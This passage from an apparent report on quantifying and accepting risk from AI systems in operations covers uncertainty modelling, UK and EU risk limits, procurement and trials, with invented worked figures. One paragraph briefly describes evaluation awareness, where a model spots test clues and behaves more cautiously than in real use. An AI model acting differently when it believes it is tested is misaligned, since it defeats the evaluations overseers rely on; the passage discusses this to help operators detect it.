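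Each round of the Monte Carlo simulation picked one of the nine experts at random and drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, so the results are a mixture of all nine views. If one expert expects a loss of £1 million and another expects £100 million, the mixture includes both estimates, whereas averaging them would give about £50 million, which neither expert expects.

SaferAI also had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, and relied on it for the other eight scenarios. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. An operator could use the same procedure for its own pathways. Unlike SaferAI, it can ask its staff how many bad plans they would accept, run an exercise, and see whose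 estimates were close.

### Carrying uncertainty through a pathway

Repeated sampling works for any pathway, whether its numbers come from experts or from data. Take the control room with staff review, and suppose that each of the three factors could be half or double its central value:

- unsafe recommendations per year: 50, 100 or 200
- share that cause harm: 1%, 2% or 4%
- average severity: £75,000, £150,000 or £300,000

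Each central value has a probability of 50%, and the low and high values have 25% each. In each round, the computer draws one value for each of the three factors and multiplies them. After many thousands of rounds, the results settle into the distribution in the middle column. The last column shows the results when the three factors are always low, central or high together.

| Expected harm per year | Factors vary independently | Factors vary together |
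|---|---|---|
| £37,500 | 1.6% | 25% |
| £75,000 | 9.4% | – |
| £150,000 | 23.4% | – |
| £300,000 | 31.3% | 50% |
| £600,000 | 23.4% | – |
| £1,200,000 | 9.4% | – |
| £2,400,000 | 1.6% | 25% |
| **Average** | **£427,000** | **£759,000** |

The central values multiply to £300,000, which is £100,000 below the baseline. The average of the independent results is higher, at £427,000, because doubling a factor adds more than halving it removes. This average is slightly worse than the baseline, but there is still about a 66% chance that the assistant reduces the expected harm. A board that saw only £300,000 or only £427,000 would miss this, along with the 11% chance that the assistant causes at least £1.2 million of harm a year on average.

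The range also shows that the share causing harm is worth measuring. If an exercise established that this share is 2%, the average would fall to £380,000 and the assistant would beat the baseline again.

The average almost doubles when the factors vary together, which can easily happen. If the staff are less attentive than the analyst thinks, they may let more failures through and also take longer to limit the damage. SaferAI draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which preserves some of these connections, since someone who expects AI to help attackers with one step probably expects it to help with the next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current models assume the factors are independent. Checking this assumption becomes harder as a model grows, because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45.

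### The charge of false precision

Critics of such calculations say that they present guesses as science. The best-known test of this criticism is the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used fault trees and event trees. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its executive summary compared nuclear accidents with familiar dangers, making the accidents look extremely unlikely.

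In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group endorsed the method and recommended using it more widely. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged the stated uncertainties "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty from one step to the next. It also found the calculations very hard to follow. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

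Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, so the study's central estimate implied a less than 5% chance of a core melt by then. One accident can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but it fits the reviewers' view that the range should have been wider. The accident fit the study's scenarios better than its probabilities. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had worried engineers. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve stuck open, and staff who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

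The charge of false precision was therefore justified for the study's stated ranges and summary, but not for its method. A list of scenarios without numbers would have been no more accurate and would have given reviewers less to criticise. Studies of AI should publish wide ranges and calculations that an outsider can follow. Adding detail to a model can make its estimates worse. Several participants in the AI workshop doubted that complex models are worthwhile when the data are poor, because the results may vary widely with assumptions that have little evidence behind them.

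How much precision an operator needs depends on the decision. The workshop report points out that two models can give different estimates of annual damage and still identify the same safeguard as best. For the water company, the reservoir alarm would still be the best first purchase if the probability of a town-wide loss with the AI were half or double the assumed 0.002. But the expected harm with the AI would be €40,000 at half that probability and €100,000 at double, compared with €70,000 without the AI. The company could therefore be confident about buying the alarm but still unsure whether to adopt the AI.

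Nobody can yet check models of AI harm against a long record of accidents, as insurers do with flood models. The workshop report suggests partial checks, such as testing one component of a model at a time or seeing whether the most important factors stay the same when the inputs change, but an inaccurate model can still pass them.

### When a past rate no longer holds

Even a well-measured failure rate describes one system at one time. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that suppliers can change an AI system without telling the organisations that use it. After an update, the operator can't assume that the old test results still apply. If the control-room assistant changed every month, each version would make only about 1,667 recommendations. Even if all of them were safe, the upper limit from the rule of three would be 36 unsafe recommendations a year, compared with three after a full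 year without a change. Testing each new version on a large fixed set of cases narrows this gap, as long as the supplier hasn't trained the model on those cases.

Conditions can change while the model stays the same, as with the new solar parks on the Dutch grid. A hospital that opens an emergency department will see different patients. Staff may also begin to use a tool for tasks that nobody tested, especially if it has worked well so far. An analyst can correct for a new mix of familiar cases by reweighting the results for each type, as with the hospital advice line, but this doesn't work for a type of case that the tests never included.

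A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Participants in the AI workshop raised this concern, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test cases often contain clues, such as invented company names or unusually tidy data, and a model that notices them may act more cautiously than it would in real work. More tests of the same kind don't help, since 60,000 clean results would only tighten the limit on how often the model fails when it recognises a test. Silent running on live data removes many of the clues. If the assistant fails once in 10,000 tests but once in 200 live cases, the operator should use the live figure and find out why the two differ.

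## When is the remaining risk acceptable?

An operator that trusts its estimate still has to decide how much harm is too much. It can't calculate that limit from the estimate, because the limit depends on what people value. According to the Open University, scientists' job is to measure risks, while society as a whole determines which ones are tolerable. Every limit also rests on an ethical view, such as that everyone deserves the same protection, though Koessler and colleagues point out that people rarely make the underlying view explicit.

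### Four criteria

Under a fixed ceiling, the operator may not exceed a stated level of risk, whatever the benefits. The argument for a ceiling is that everyone has a right to a minimum level of protection, which nobody should be able to trade away for benefits such as cheaper electricity. However, a ceiling gives an operator just below it no reason to reduce the risk further.

An operator can instead require the AI to be no worse than the present system. People already live with that system's risk, so adopting the AI wouldn't make them less safe on average. But this test is too easy to pass if the present system is bad. Doctors at the skin clinic now send home 12 melanoma patients a year by mistake. An AI that reduced this to 11 would pass, even if a cheap second opinion could reduce it to six.

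British safety law often requires operators to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Operators must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. The rule gives them a reason to improve at any level of risk, but Koessler and colleagues cite critics who find it vague and say it encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

Finally, the operator can accept a risk if the benefits are greater than the harm. This criterion takes into account the benefits lost by refusing a useful technology. But the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, objects in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper limit on risk.

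The criteria can give different results for the same system. Suppose the water company's AI also saves €90,000 a year in electricity, and the company has set a limit of one town-wide loss of water per 1,000 years.

| Criterion | The AI without extra safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | One town-wide loss in 500 years | Fails |
| No worse than the present system | €60,000 of harm a year, compared with €70,000 | Passes |
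| As low as reasonably practicable | A €4,000 alarm would remove €20,000 of harm | Fails |
| Benefit greater than harm | €90,000 of benefit, compared with €60,000 of harm | Passes |

With the alarm, the AI would also meet the ceiling. To satisfy ALARP, the company would have to buy the pressure limiter and probably hire the standby engineer, since each should remove more harm than it costs. If the AI instead raised the expected harm to €85,000, it would still pass the benefit test but would be worse than the present system.

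### The UK's limits on individual risk

HSE combines a ceiling with ALARP. It divides risks into three regions, using the yearly probability that a particular person dies:

| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

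The stricter ceiling for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE considers an annual risk of death of one in a million very low because the annual risk from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in 100. Even below one in a million, an employer must take any further precautions that are reasonably practicable.

HSE describes these figures as guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of one in 1,000. In 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidance for inspectors on ALARP but did not intend to change the framework's principles. According to HSE minutes (2026), employers' duty to manage workplace risks includes risks from AI.

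An operator has to apply the limits to the people most at risk. Suppose the grid operator also uses its assistant to plan which lines to switch off before repair crews work on them, and mistakes cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year among 500 workers. The average risk is one in 50,000 a year, well within the tolerable region. But if only ten of those workers touch the lines, each of them faces a risk of one in 1,000 a year, which is at the limit even without counting the other dangers in their jobs.

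### Gross disproportion

In the tolerable region, the operator may stop adding safeguards only when the cost of any further practicable safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The English case *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949) established this test for employers. Under it, a safeguard that costs slightly more than it is worth is still compulsory.

HSE has no formula for "grossly", but it reports rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 public inquiry. For risks to workers, a safety measure could cost up to three times its benefit. For risks to the public, the factor was two for low risks and ten for high ones.

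Suppose an extra check on the switched-off lines would halve the risk to the repair crews, preventing 0.005 deaths a year. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so in that year's prices the check is worth £5,000 a year. If it costs £12,000 a year, it would fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits. But the cost is only 2.4 times the benefit, so under the rule of thumb for workers the operator has to buy it. At £20,000 a year, the cost would be four times the benefit and the operator might be able to refuse.

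That refusal would be easy to challenge. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* explains that the permitted factor rises with the risk, and the ten workers who touch the lines are already at the limit. HSE also expects employers to test their assumptions. If mistakes caused 0.02 deaths a year instead of 0.01, the £20,000 check would cost only twice its benefit. HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument, or as a reason to abandon established good practice. If crews normally test a line for voltage before touching it, the operator can't drop the test just because the AI has made it look like poor value.

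### Setting the limit in advance

Ziosi and colleagues describe how organisations following risk management standards choose their criteria during planning, before they analyse the risk. The order matters because, as Koessler and colleagues explain, a company that already has an estimate has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. If the control-room board saw the average of £427,000 from the calculation with uncertain inputs and then set its limit at £450,000, nobody could tell whether it would have chosen the same limit before seeing the estimate.

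Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that thresholds expressed in the same unit for different dangers help a company spend its safety budget consistently. They add that a threshold leaves the company free to choose its own safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing quickly.

However, a threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. If the control-room project team would lose its assistant when the estimate reached £400,000, it might prefer the most optimistic figure for staff attention. Someone with no stake in the project should therefore check the inputs. Crossing a threshold can also have milder consequences than a ban, such as requiring the company to run more tests, notify its board or ask a regulator for permission.

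Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers of advanced AI use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still unreliable. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. An operator can often rely on its risk thresholds more than a developer can, because the operator knows its own exposure, users and safeguards. This advantage is greatest for common failures and much smaller for rare disasters.

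### Why an average hides rare catastrophes

The control room's expected harm with staff review was £300,000 a year. Suppose the assistant also adds a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a regional blackout that costs £500 million. This adds

0.001 × £500,000,000 = £500,000 per year.

Reviewed use then totals £800,000, twice the £400,000 baseline. Before the operator counted the blackout, the assistant looked £100,000 better than the baseline.

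The operator probably couldn't tell this from its own records, because there is a 99% chance of ten years without such a blackout, and losses in those years would average about £300,000. The assistant matches the baseline only if the chance of a blackout is at most one in 5,000 a year.

Even the corrected average leaves out something important. Imagine another assistant that never causes a blackout but causes an average of eight harmful events a year, each costing £100,000. Its expected harm is also £800,000. If the events are independent, the two compare as follows:

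| Probability of losing more than this in a year | Assistant with a rare blackout | Assistant with frequent small losses |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 86% | Almost 100% |
| £500,000 | 14% | 81% |
| £1 million | 0.6% | 18% |
| £10 million | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| £100 million | 0.1% | Almost 0 |

A loss-exceedance curve gives, for each size of loss, the probability that a year's losses will exceed it. The area under the curve equals the expected annual harm, so curves with very different shapes can have the same expected harm.

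An operator with reserves of £20 million could survive almost any year with the second assistant, whereas the first has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bankrupting it. The operator can use the curve to set a limit on large losses as well as on the average loss. For example, it might require the chance of losing more than £20 million in a year to be below 1 in 10,000.

### Accidents that kill many people

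Safety regulators use a similar curve for deaths, called an F–N curve, which shows the frequency (*F*) of accidents that kill *N* or more people. HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people is higher than one in 5,000 a year. It based its criteria on a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

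Regulators can extend this single point to other numbers of deaths, for example by making the permitted frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths. An accident that kills twice as many people may then happen only half as often. Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant could cause two kinds of accident. One would kill ten people and has a yearly probability of one in 2,000. The other would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of one in 8,000.

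| Deaths in one accident | Yearly frequency | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,000 | Passes |
| 50 or more | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Passes |
| 100 or more | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Fails |

The frequency in the top row includes both accidents, since each kills at least ten people. The plant exceeds the limit only because of the larger accident. A regulator especially averse to disasters could make the limit fall with the square of the number of deaths, which would lower it to one in 20,000 for 100 deaths.

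HSE warns that its criterion may not suit other kinds of risk, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush. The same caution applies to blackouts, in which people may die in many separate places for different reasons. The public's reaction also depends on more than the number of deaths. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that offer adventure activities, even though such deaths had been rare.

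### Who may accept a risk

Once there is a limit, someone needs the authority to apply it. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* is a safety standard for military systems. Analysts combine the severity and probability of each hazard's effects into one of four risk levels. The standard leaves the choice of officials to separate department instructions, which send larger risks to more senior people:

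| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | The manager of the programme | No |
| Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes | Yes |
| High | The head of acquisition for the service, such as the Air Force | Yes |

An official must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document* quotes the rule that the users' representative must formally agree before the official accepts a serious or high risk. If accident reports or other experience later show that a risk is higher or lower than the official thought, someone must accept the revised risk. AFLCMC (2023), a US Air Force centre that manages equipment, requires a database of the serious and high risks that senior officials have accepted.

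A grid operator could adopt a similar system. The control-room manager might have the authority to accept the risk of an event that costs £150,000, but only the board could accept the risk of a £500 million blackout. A representative of the repair crews would have to agree to any serious risk to the crews' lives.

Accepting hazards one at a time can still hide the total risk. If ten hazards each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing the blackout, their combined chance is about one in 1,000 per year. A manager might accept each hazard separately without the board seeing the combined figure.

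### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires a risk management process throughout the life of any AI system that the Act classifies as high-risk. The provider, usually the supplier, must identify and evaluate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce these risks through design where technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and inform the organisations that use the system. Under Article 9(5), which Koessler and colleagues quote, the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must both be "judged to be acceptable".

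The Act sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk and doesn't specify which criterion the provider should use, so one provider could compare its system with existing practice while another weighs benefits against harm. This flexibility is understandable in a law that covers both recruitment software and water supply, but an operator should still ask which criterion its provider used. The operator also has to judge the risk in its own organisation.

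The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

### Deaths, rights and money

Some critics reject adding up harms because deaths, rights and money have no common unit. HSE concedes part of this, noting that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, or for people's special dread of cancer.

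We can put a value on safety without pricing anyone's life. Suppose a million people would each pay £1 to reduce their own risk of death by one in a million. Together they would pay £1 million to prevent, on average, one death. HSE's value has this meaning, and HSE stresses that it isn't what society or a court would consider a particular person's life to be worth. The approach works best for small risks spread over many people, and badly for rights. For example, if an AI system wrongly accuses someone of fraud, the money they lose while their account is frozen doesn't measure the injustice.

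An operator can report deaths, injuries, violations of rights and money separately instead of weighting them into a single total. If one option is better on every measure, the choice is easy. Otherwise, a board has to decide openly whether, for example, saving £1 million a year justifies one more serious injury every ten years. The board still can't avoid comparing lives with money, since refusing a £3 million safeguard that would prevent one death implies a limit on what it will pay. But separate figures let the people affected see the trade-off.

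For some harms, the operator may prefer a hard constraint, a rule that no benefit can override. An operator can't guarantee a constraint such as "no deaths", so a useful one restricts something the operator controls. A bank could forbid its AI to close an account without a person's decision, and a grid operator could prevent its AI from switching off the power line to a hospital.

### When some people gain and others lose

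The water company's AI reduced the total harm but increased the harm to its customers. Compensation can put this right for lost money, but not for deaths. Suppose the skin clinic tests another AI and separates its results by skin colour. The figures are invented:

| Melanoma patients | Number per year | Sent home by mistake now | Sent home by mistake with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 180 | 10 (6%) | 6 (3%) |
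| Darker skin | 20 | 2 (10%) | 5 (25%) |
| **All** | **200** | **12 (6%)** | **11 (6%)** |

The AI would prevent one mistake a year overall, but patients with darker skin would be two and a half times as likely to be sent home. A clinic that saw only the bottom row would probably adopt it.

Suppose the clinic instead requires that no group become less safe. It could then use the AI only for patients with lighter skin until the supplier improves it, and keep the present method for everyone else. Doctors would send home 6 + 2 = 8 patients by mistake, fewer than under either of the other options. Such a requirement won't always reduce the total, but here the clinic can find a better option by looking at each group's figures as well as the total.

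Regulators already consider who bears a risk as well as its average level. HSE calculated that gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is below its level for broadly acceptable risks. It still pursued landlords who had skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants, often young people, faced a greater risk. It also applies somewhat different criteria to proposed schools, hospitals and old people's homes near chemical plants, because their occupants are more vulnerable.

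### Choosing when a probability is unknown

Estimates from tests and experts may be too weak to distinguish a one in 500 chance of a blackout from a one in 100,000 chance. When there is good reason to fear serious harm but the evidence is too uncertain for a normal assessment, HSE favours precaution. Its analysts build credible scenarios, from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, and choose controls that suit them. For example, they might assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it.

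Precaution protects people from harm that nobody can yet measure. However, HSE acknowledges that decisions based on unrealistic worst cases can cause needless alarm and excessive costs. Precaution can also unfairly favour the status quo because, as Kaplan and Garrick argued, the analysis of any alternative is incomplete too.

An alternative is to choose an option that works reasonably well across the whole plausible range. Suppose the control room could limit its assistant to lines where a failure can't spread beyond one district, so that the worst event would cost £20 million instead of £500 million. Staff would plan the other lines by hand, and the ordinary harm would rise from £300,000 to £330,000 a year.

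| Yearly chance of the worst event | No assistant | Full use | Limited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £400,000 | £305,000 | £330,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 | £334,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £400,000 | £800,000 | £350,000 |
| 1 in 500 | £400,000 | £1,300,000 | £370,000 |

Limited use is better than no assistant in every row, and would be until the chance reached about one in 286. Full use is better than limited use only if the chance is below one in 16,000, and then by at most £30,000 a year. The operator can therefore choose limited use without knowing the probability.

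The table still depends on the £20 million figure and on a list of things that could go wrong. HSE distinguishes uncertainty about known dangers from ignorance of dangers nobody has considered. To reduce ignorance, it recommends involving people from many disciplines and being open about the analysis. Limiting what the AI can control also helps, because it can contain the damage from causes nobody foresaw.

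### Estimates and safety cases

Many industries that could cause major accidents have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The author states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For limited use of the control-room assistant, the claims might be:

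| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator has looked thoroughly for hazards | A System-Theoretic Process Analysis and a record of who took part |
| Staff stop most unsafe plans | Exercises with the assistant's real mistakes |
| One plan can't black out the region | Grid simulations and a check of the assistant's permissions |
| The remaining risk is within the limits | The estimate of expected harm and its loss-exceedance curve |
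| Further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate | The cost and effect of each safeguard the operator rejected |

Operators can use an estimate of expected harm to compare options and see which safeguard removes the most harm. In a safety case, they must explain why the estimate should be believed and address matters that have no useful probability, such as whether the search for hazards was thorough. But whoever writes the safety case usually wants approval and may look mainly for supporting evidence.

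Nuclear engineers already use estimates in this way. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British reactor design compares the calculated risks with numerical targets that correspond to HSE's broadly acceptable region. According to the report, meeting these targets is important support for an ALARP argument under HSE's guidance. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, says that its numerical targets for accidents are not legal limits and that companies may use other approaches.

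An AI operator can follow the same practice. If the estimate is above a limit, the safety case fails until the operator reduces the risk or finds an error in the estimate. If the estimate is below the limit, the operator still has to show that it has followed good practice and installed every reasonably practicable safeguard.

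## How can the estimate inform the purchase and operation of an AI system?

Much of the evidence for an estimate has to come from the supplier, and an operator has the most power to demand it before signing a contract. A rough first estimate shows which evidence to demand. Suppose the grid operator has not yet bought its control-room assistant. The operator can use the estimate to compare bids, decide whether to pay for a trial, set the assistant's permissions and decide when to stop using it. The control-room figures below are again invented.

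### Who supplies which numbers

Neither the developers of an AI model nor its users can make the estimate alone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers know the model's limitations but not how customers will use it. Users know how they will use it, and so what happens if it fails, but may not know its weaknesses. Smaller companies often come between the two, adapting the model for a particular purpose.

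| Number | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| Failure rate for each type of case, with the number of tests | Supplier |
| Frequency of updates; longest credible outage | Supplier |
| Uses per year and mix of cases | Operator |
| Share of failures that staff and other safeguards stop | Operator, by testing the supplier's product |
| Severity of each kind of harm | Operator |
| Baseline | Operator |

Suppose 0.5% of an assistant's recommendations are unsafe. The grid operator asks for 20,000 recommendations a year, 2% of the unsafe ones cause harm, and each harmful event costs £150,000, which gives the £300,000 calculated earlier. A smaller operator asks for only 2,000 a year, but 20% of the unsafe ones cause harm, at £20,000 each, so its expected harm is £40,000. The supplier can give both customers the 0.5% figure, provided that their conditions resemble those in its tests, but it needs the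 other three figures from each customer to calculate that customer's total.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why users may not learn about a risk. Suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not know about it, or it may arise only when several companies' products work together. A contract can require a supplier to disclose what it knows, but the operator has to find the other risks by testing the complete system.

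### Comparing bids

The operator can turn its estimate into a requirement, for example that no more than 1% of recommendations may be unsafe. Under R-BED, the evaluation method Srivastava proposes, evaluators must set such a limit before the test and accept a claim only if the upper bound on the failure rate is within it. By the rule of three, a bidder would need about 300 independent tests without a failure to meet the 1% limit. Ten failures in 2,000 tests would also meet it, because the upper bound is then about 0.85%. With only 100 tests and no failures, the upper bound is 3%, so the claim remains "unresolved", and Srivastava doesn't allow an operator to treat an unresolved claim as safe.

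Suppose two bidders meet the requirement, and the operator then tests each product in an exercise with its own staff:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations per year | 100 | 60 |
| Share that cause harm | 2% | 5% |
| Expected harm per year | £300,000 | £450,000 |
| Price per year | £250,000 | £150,000 |
| **Harm plus price** | **£550,000** | **£600,000** |

Supplier B's product is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, but its explanations are so convincing that staff accept more of its bad plans. Supplier A is therefore the better choice, unless its product breaks one of the limits the operator set in advance.

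### Suppliers who tune their evidence

Suppliers will optimise for whatever formula the buyer uses, which can be a good thing. If bidders for the hospital advice line know that the formula counts a missed emergency as 100 times as harmful as a needless trip, they will try to miss fewer emergencies, which is what the hospital wants. This becomes a problem when a supplier improves its test results without improving the product, for example by training the model on the test cases.

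A supplier can also report results selectively without cheating on any single test. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. A supplier that tests 20 such versions and reports only the best result has about a 64% chance of reporting no failures. Buyers can reduce this problem by requiring suppliers to register each test in advance and report every result.

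The operator can also publish the severity of each error but keep the test cases secret. Suppose Supplier A reports a failure rate of 0.5% on published cases, but its product fails on 20 of 1,000 secret cases, or 2%. At 2%, the expected harm is £1.2 million instead of £300,000. The operator should use the higher figure unless it finds that the secret cases were unusually difficult.

Testing a model on the supplier's servers reveals the secret test cases to the supplier, so the operator has to retire cases after use or test a copy of the model on its own computers. Independent testers can help, but they may want repeat business from the company they test. Srivastava's highest level of independence is an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. Hiring such a tester is expensive for a small water company, though several companies could share the cost and the test cases. Each company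 would still have to run its own staff exercises.

### What a trial is worth

Staff may check carefully in an exercise but become less attentive in daily work. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 75% chance that its staff would keep checking Supplier A's recommendations, in which case the expected harm would be £300,000 a year, and a 25% chance that they would approve everything, in which case it would be £3 million. The baseline harm is £400,000, and the assistant brings £800,000 a year in other benefits after subtracting its price.

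| Value over one year | Staff keep checking (75%) | Staff approve everything (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other benefits | £800,000 | £800,000 | £800,000 |
| Baseline harm avoided | £400,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Harm with the AI | −£300,000 | −£3,000,000 | −£975,000 |
| **Adopt without a trial** | **£900,000** | **−£1,800,000** | **£225,000** |
| **Adopt only if staff keep checking** | **£900,000** | **£0** | **£675,000** |

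Adopting the assistant without knowing how staff will behave is worth £225,000 on average. An operator that knew in advance would adopt it only in the good case, for an average value of 0.75 × £900,000 = £675,000. A trial that showed how staff would behave would therefore be worth up to the difference, £450,000, over one year.

Real trials are less reliable. Suppose this one wrongly rejects the assistant 10% of the time when staff check properly, and wrongly approves it 20% of the time when they don't. The average value is then

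0.75 × 0.9 × £900,000 − 0.25 × 0.2 × £1,800,000 = £517,500,

so the trial is worth £292,500. Delay reduces its value further, because the operator goes without the benefits while it waits.

The trial can be small. In this example, staff who check properly stop nine unsafe plans in ten. If the operator planted 20 unsafe plans among the real ones during routine work, these staff would let about two through, while staff who approve everything would let through all 20. Separate software would have to stop the planted plans from reaching the grid. A trial is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. For instance, if the harm in the bad case were only £1 million, adoption would still be worth £200,000 in that case, so an operator that judged by average value would adopt the assistant whatever the trial showed.

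### The right to withdraw

The operator could instead adopt the assistant and withdraw it if things go badly. It should expect two harmful events a year if staff keep checking and 20 if they don't, which is 0.5 or five in the first three months. After those three months, it can update the original 25% according to how likely each number of events was in each case. If the events are independent, the result is:

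| Harmful events in three months | Probability that staff approve everything |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 79% |

Keeping the assistant is worthwhile on average as long as this probability is below one third, so the operator should withdraw it after three harmful events. Under this rule, the operator would wrongly withdraw a good system about 1% of the time and keep a bad one about 12% of the time. If the operator can withdraw quickly and without charge, the rule raises the average value of adoption from £225,000 to about £513,000. The right to withdraw is therefore worth almost £290,000, and a perfect trial beforehand would add only about £160,000.

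However, five harmful events would occur on average before the operator withdrew a bad system, whereas a trial with planted mistakes needn't harm anyone. Counting events also gives no warning of a rare disaster such as a regional blackout.

### What US procurement rules require

Two April 2025 memoranda govern how US federal agencies use and buy AI. M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office (OMB), covers use. According to the National Law Review, agencies must provide human oversight of high-impact AI, offer affected people remedies or appeals, and pause any system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. They must also publish their risk determinations and justify any exceptions.

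In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), Vought (2025) tells agencies to obtain effective and trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way. Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance* summarises the steps, from identifying risks and researching the market to closing the contract. OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) also lists risk management obligations and protections for interoperability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says agencies will use performance-based techniques, in which the buyer specifies the result it wants and the supplier decides how to achieve it. An agency could express that result as a maximum rate of harmful failures.

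A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds requirements for language models. It gave agencies until March 2026 to put its principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality into their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that suppliers must provide benchmark scores for accuracy and bias.

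Published summaries of these rules cover risk management, monitoring and test scores, but include no duty to estimate expected harm as a number. So an agency can receive many of the supplier's numbers without having to combine them with the agency's own.

Contract terms are becoming more specific. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, has issued an AI clause that takes effect on 19 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause lets the government run its own automated assessments of a language model and suspend its use at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. If the government ends the contract for cause, the clause also caps what the supplier owes for decommissioning at 25% of the order. On a $2 million order, the cap would be $500,000,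 so an agency that spent $800,000 on removing the system would pay $300,000 itself. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that some commenters on the drafts are relieved but still worry about how the clause will work in practice.

The Defense Department gives suppliers 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the language-model rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A control room would receive more than 1,100 further recommendations in those three weeks, about six of them unsafe, so a deadline that may be reasonable for a dispute about bias could be too long for a safety problem. These rules apply to federal purchases, but a private operator can negotiate the same rights to test the product and suspend its use.

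### Critical suppliers to finance

British and European financial rules deal with suppliers that many firms depend on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that UK firms must identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption they could tolerate. They must be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. These requirements also cover AI systems that support such services.

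The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system's stability or public confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators published rules for these suppliers in November 2024. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to firms since January 2025, requires them to test their resilience, report incidents and manage the risks from their suppliers. It also puts critical technology suppliers under direct oversight, which helps with common-cause failures.

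Shelby describes no duty to estimate expected harm. An impact tolerance can be a number, such as four hours without payments, but it limits severity and does not estimate probability. A bank can calculate one part of its expected harm by multiplying the chance of a longer outage by the outage's cost.

A tolerance in hours also doesn't cover an AI system that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model that becomes less accurate as a bank starts lending to a new group of customers. The model still scores every application on time, so the bank records no outage. Shelby proposes deciding in advance how inaccurate the scores can become before the service counts as having failed. A bank could apply this by setting a maximum number of wrong decisions a day alongside its maximum hours of outage.

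### Liability and insurance

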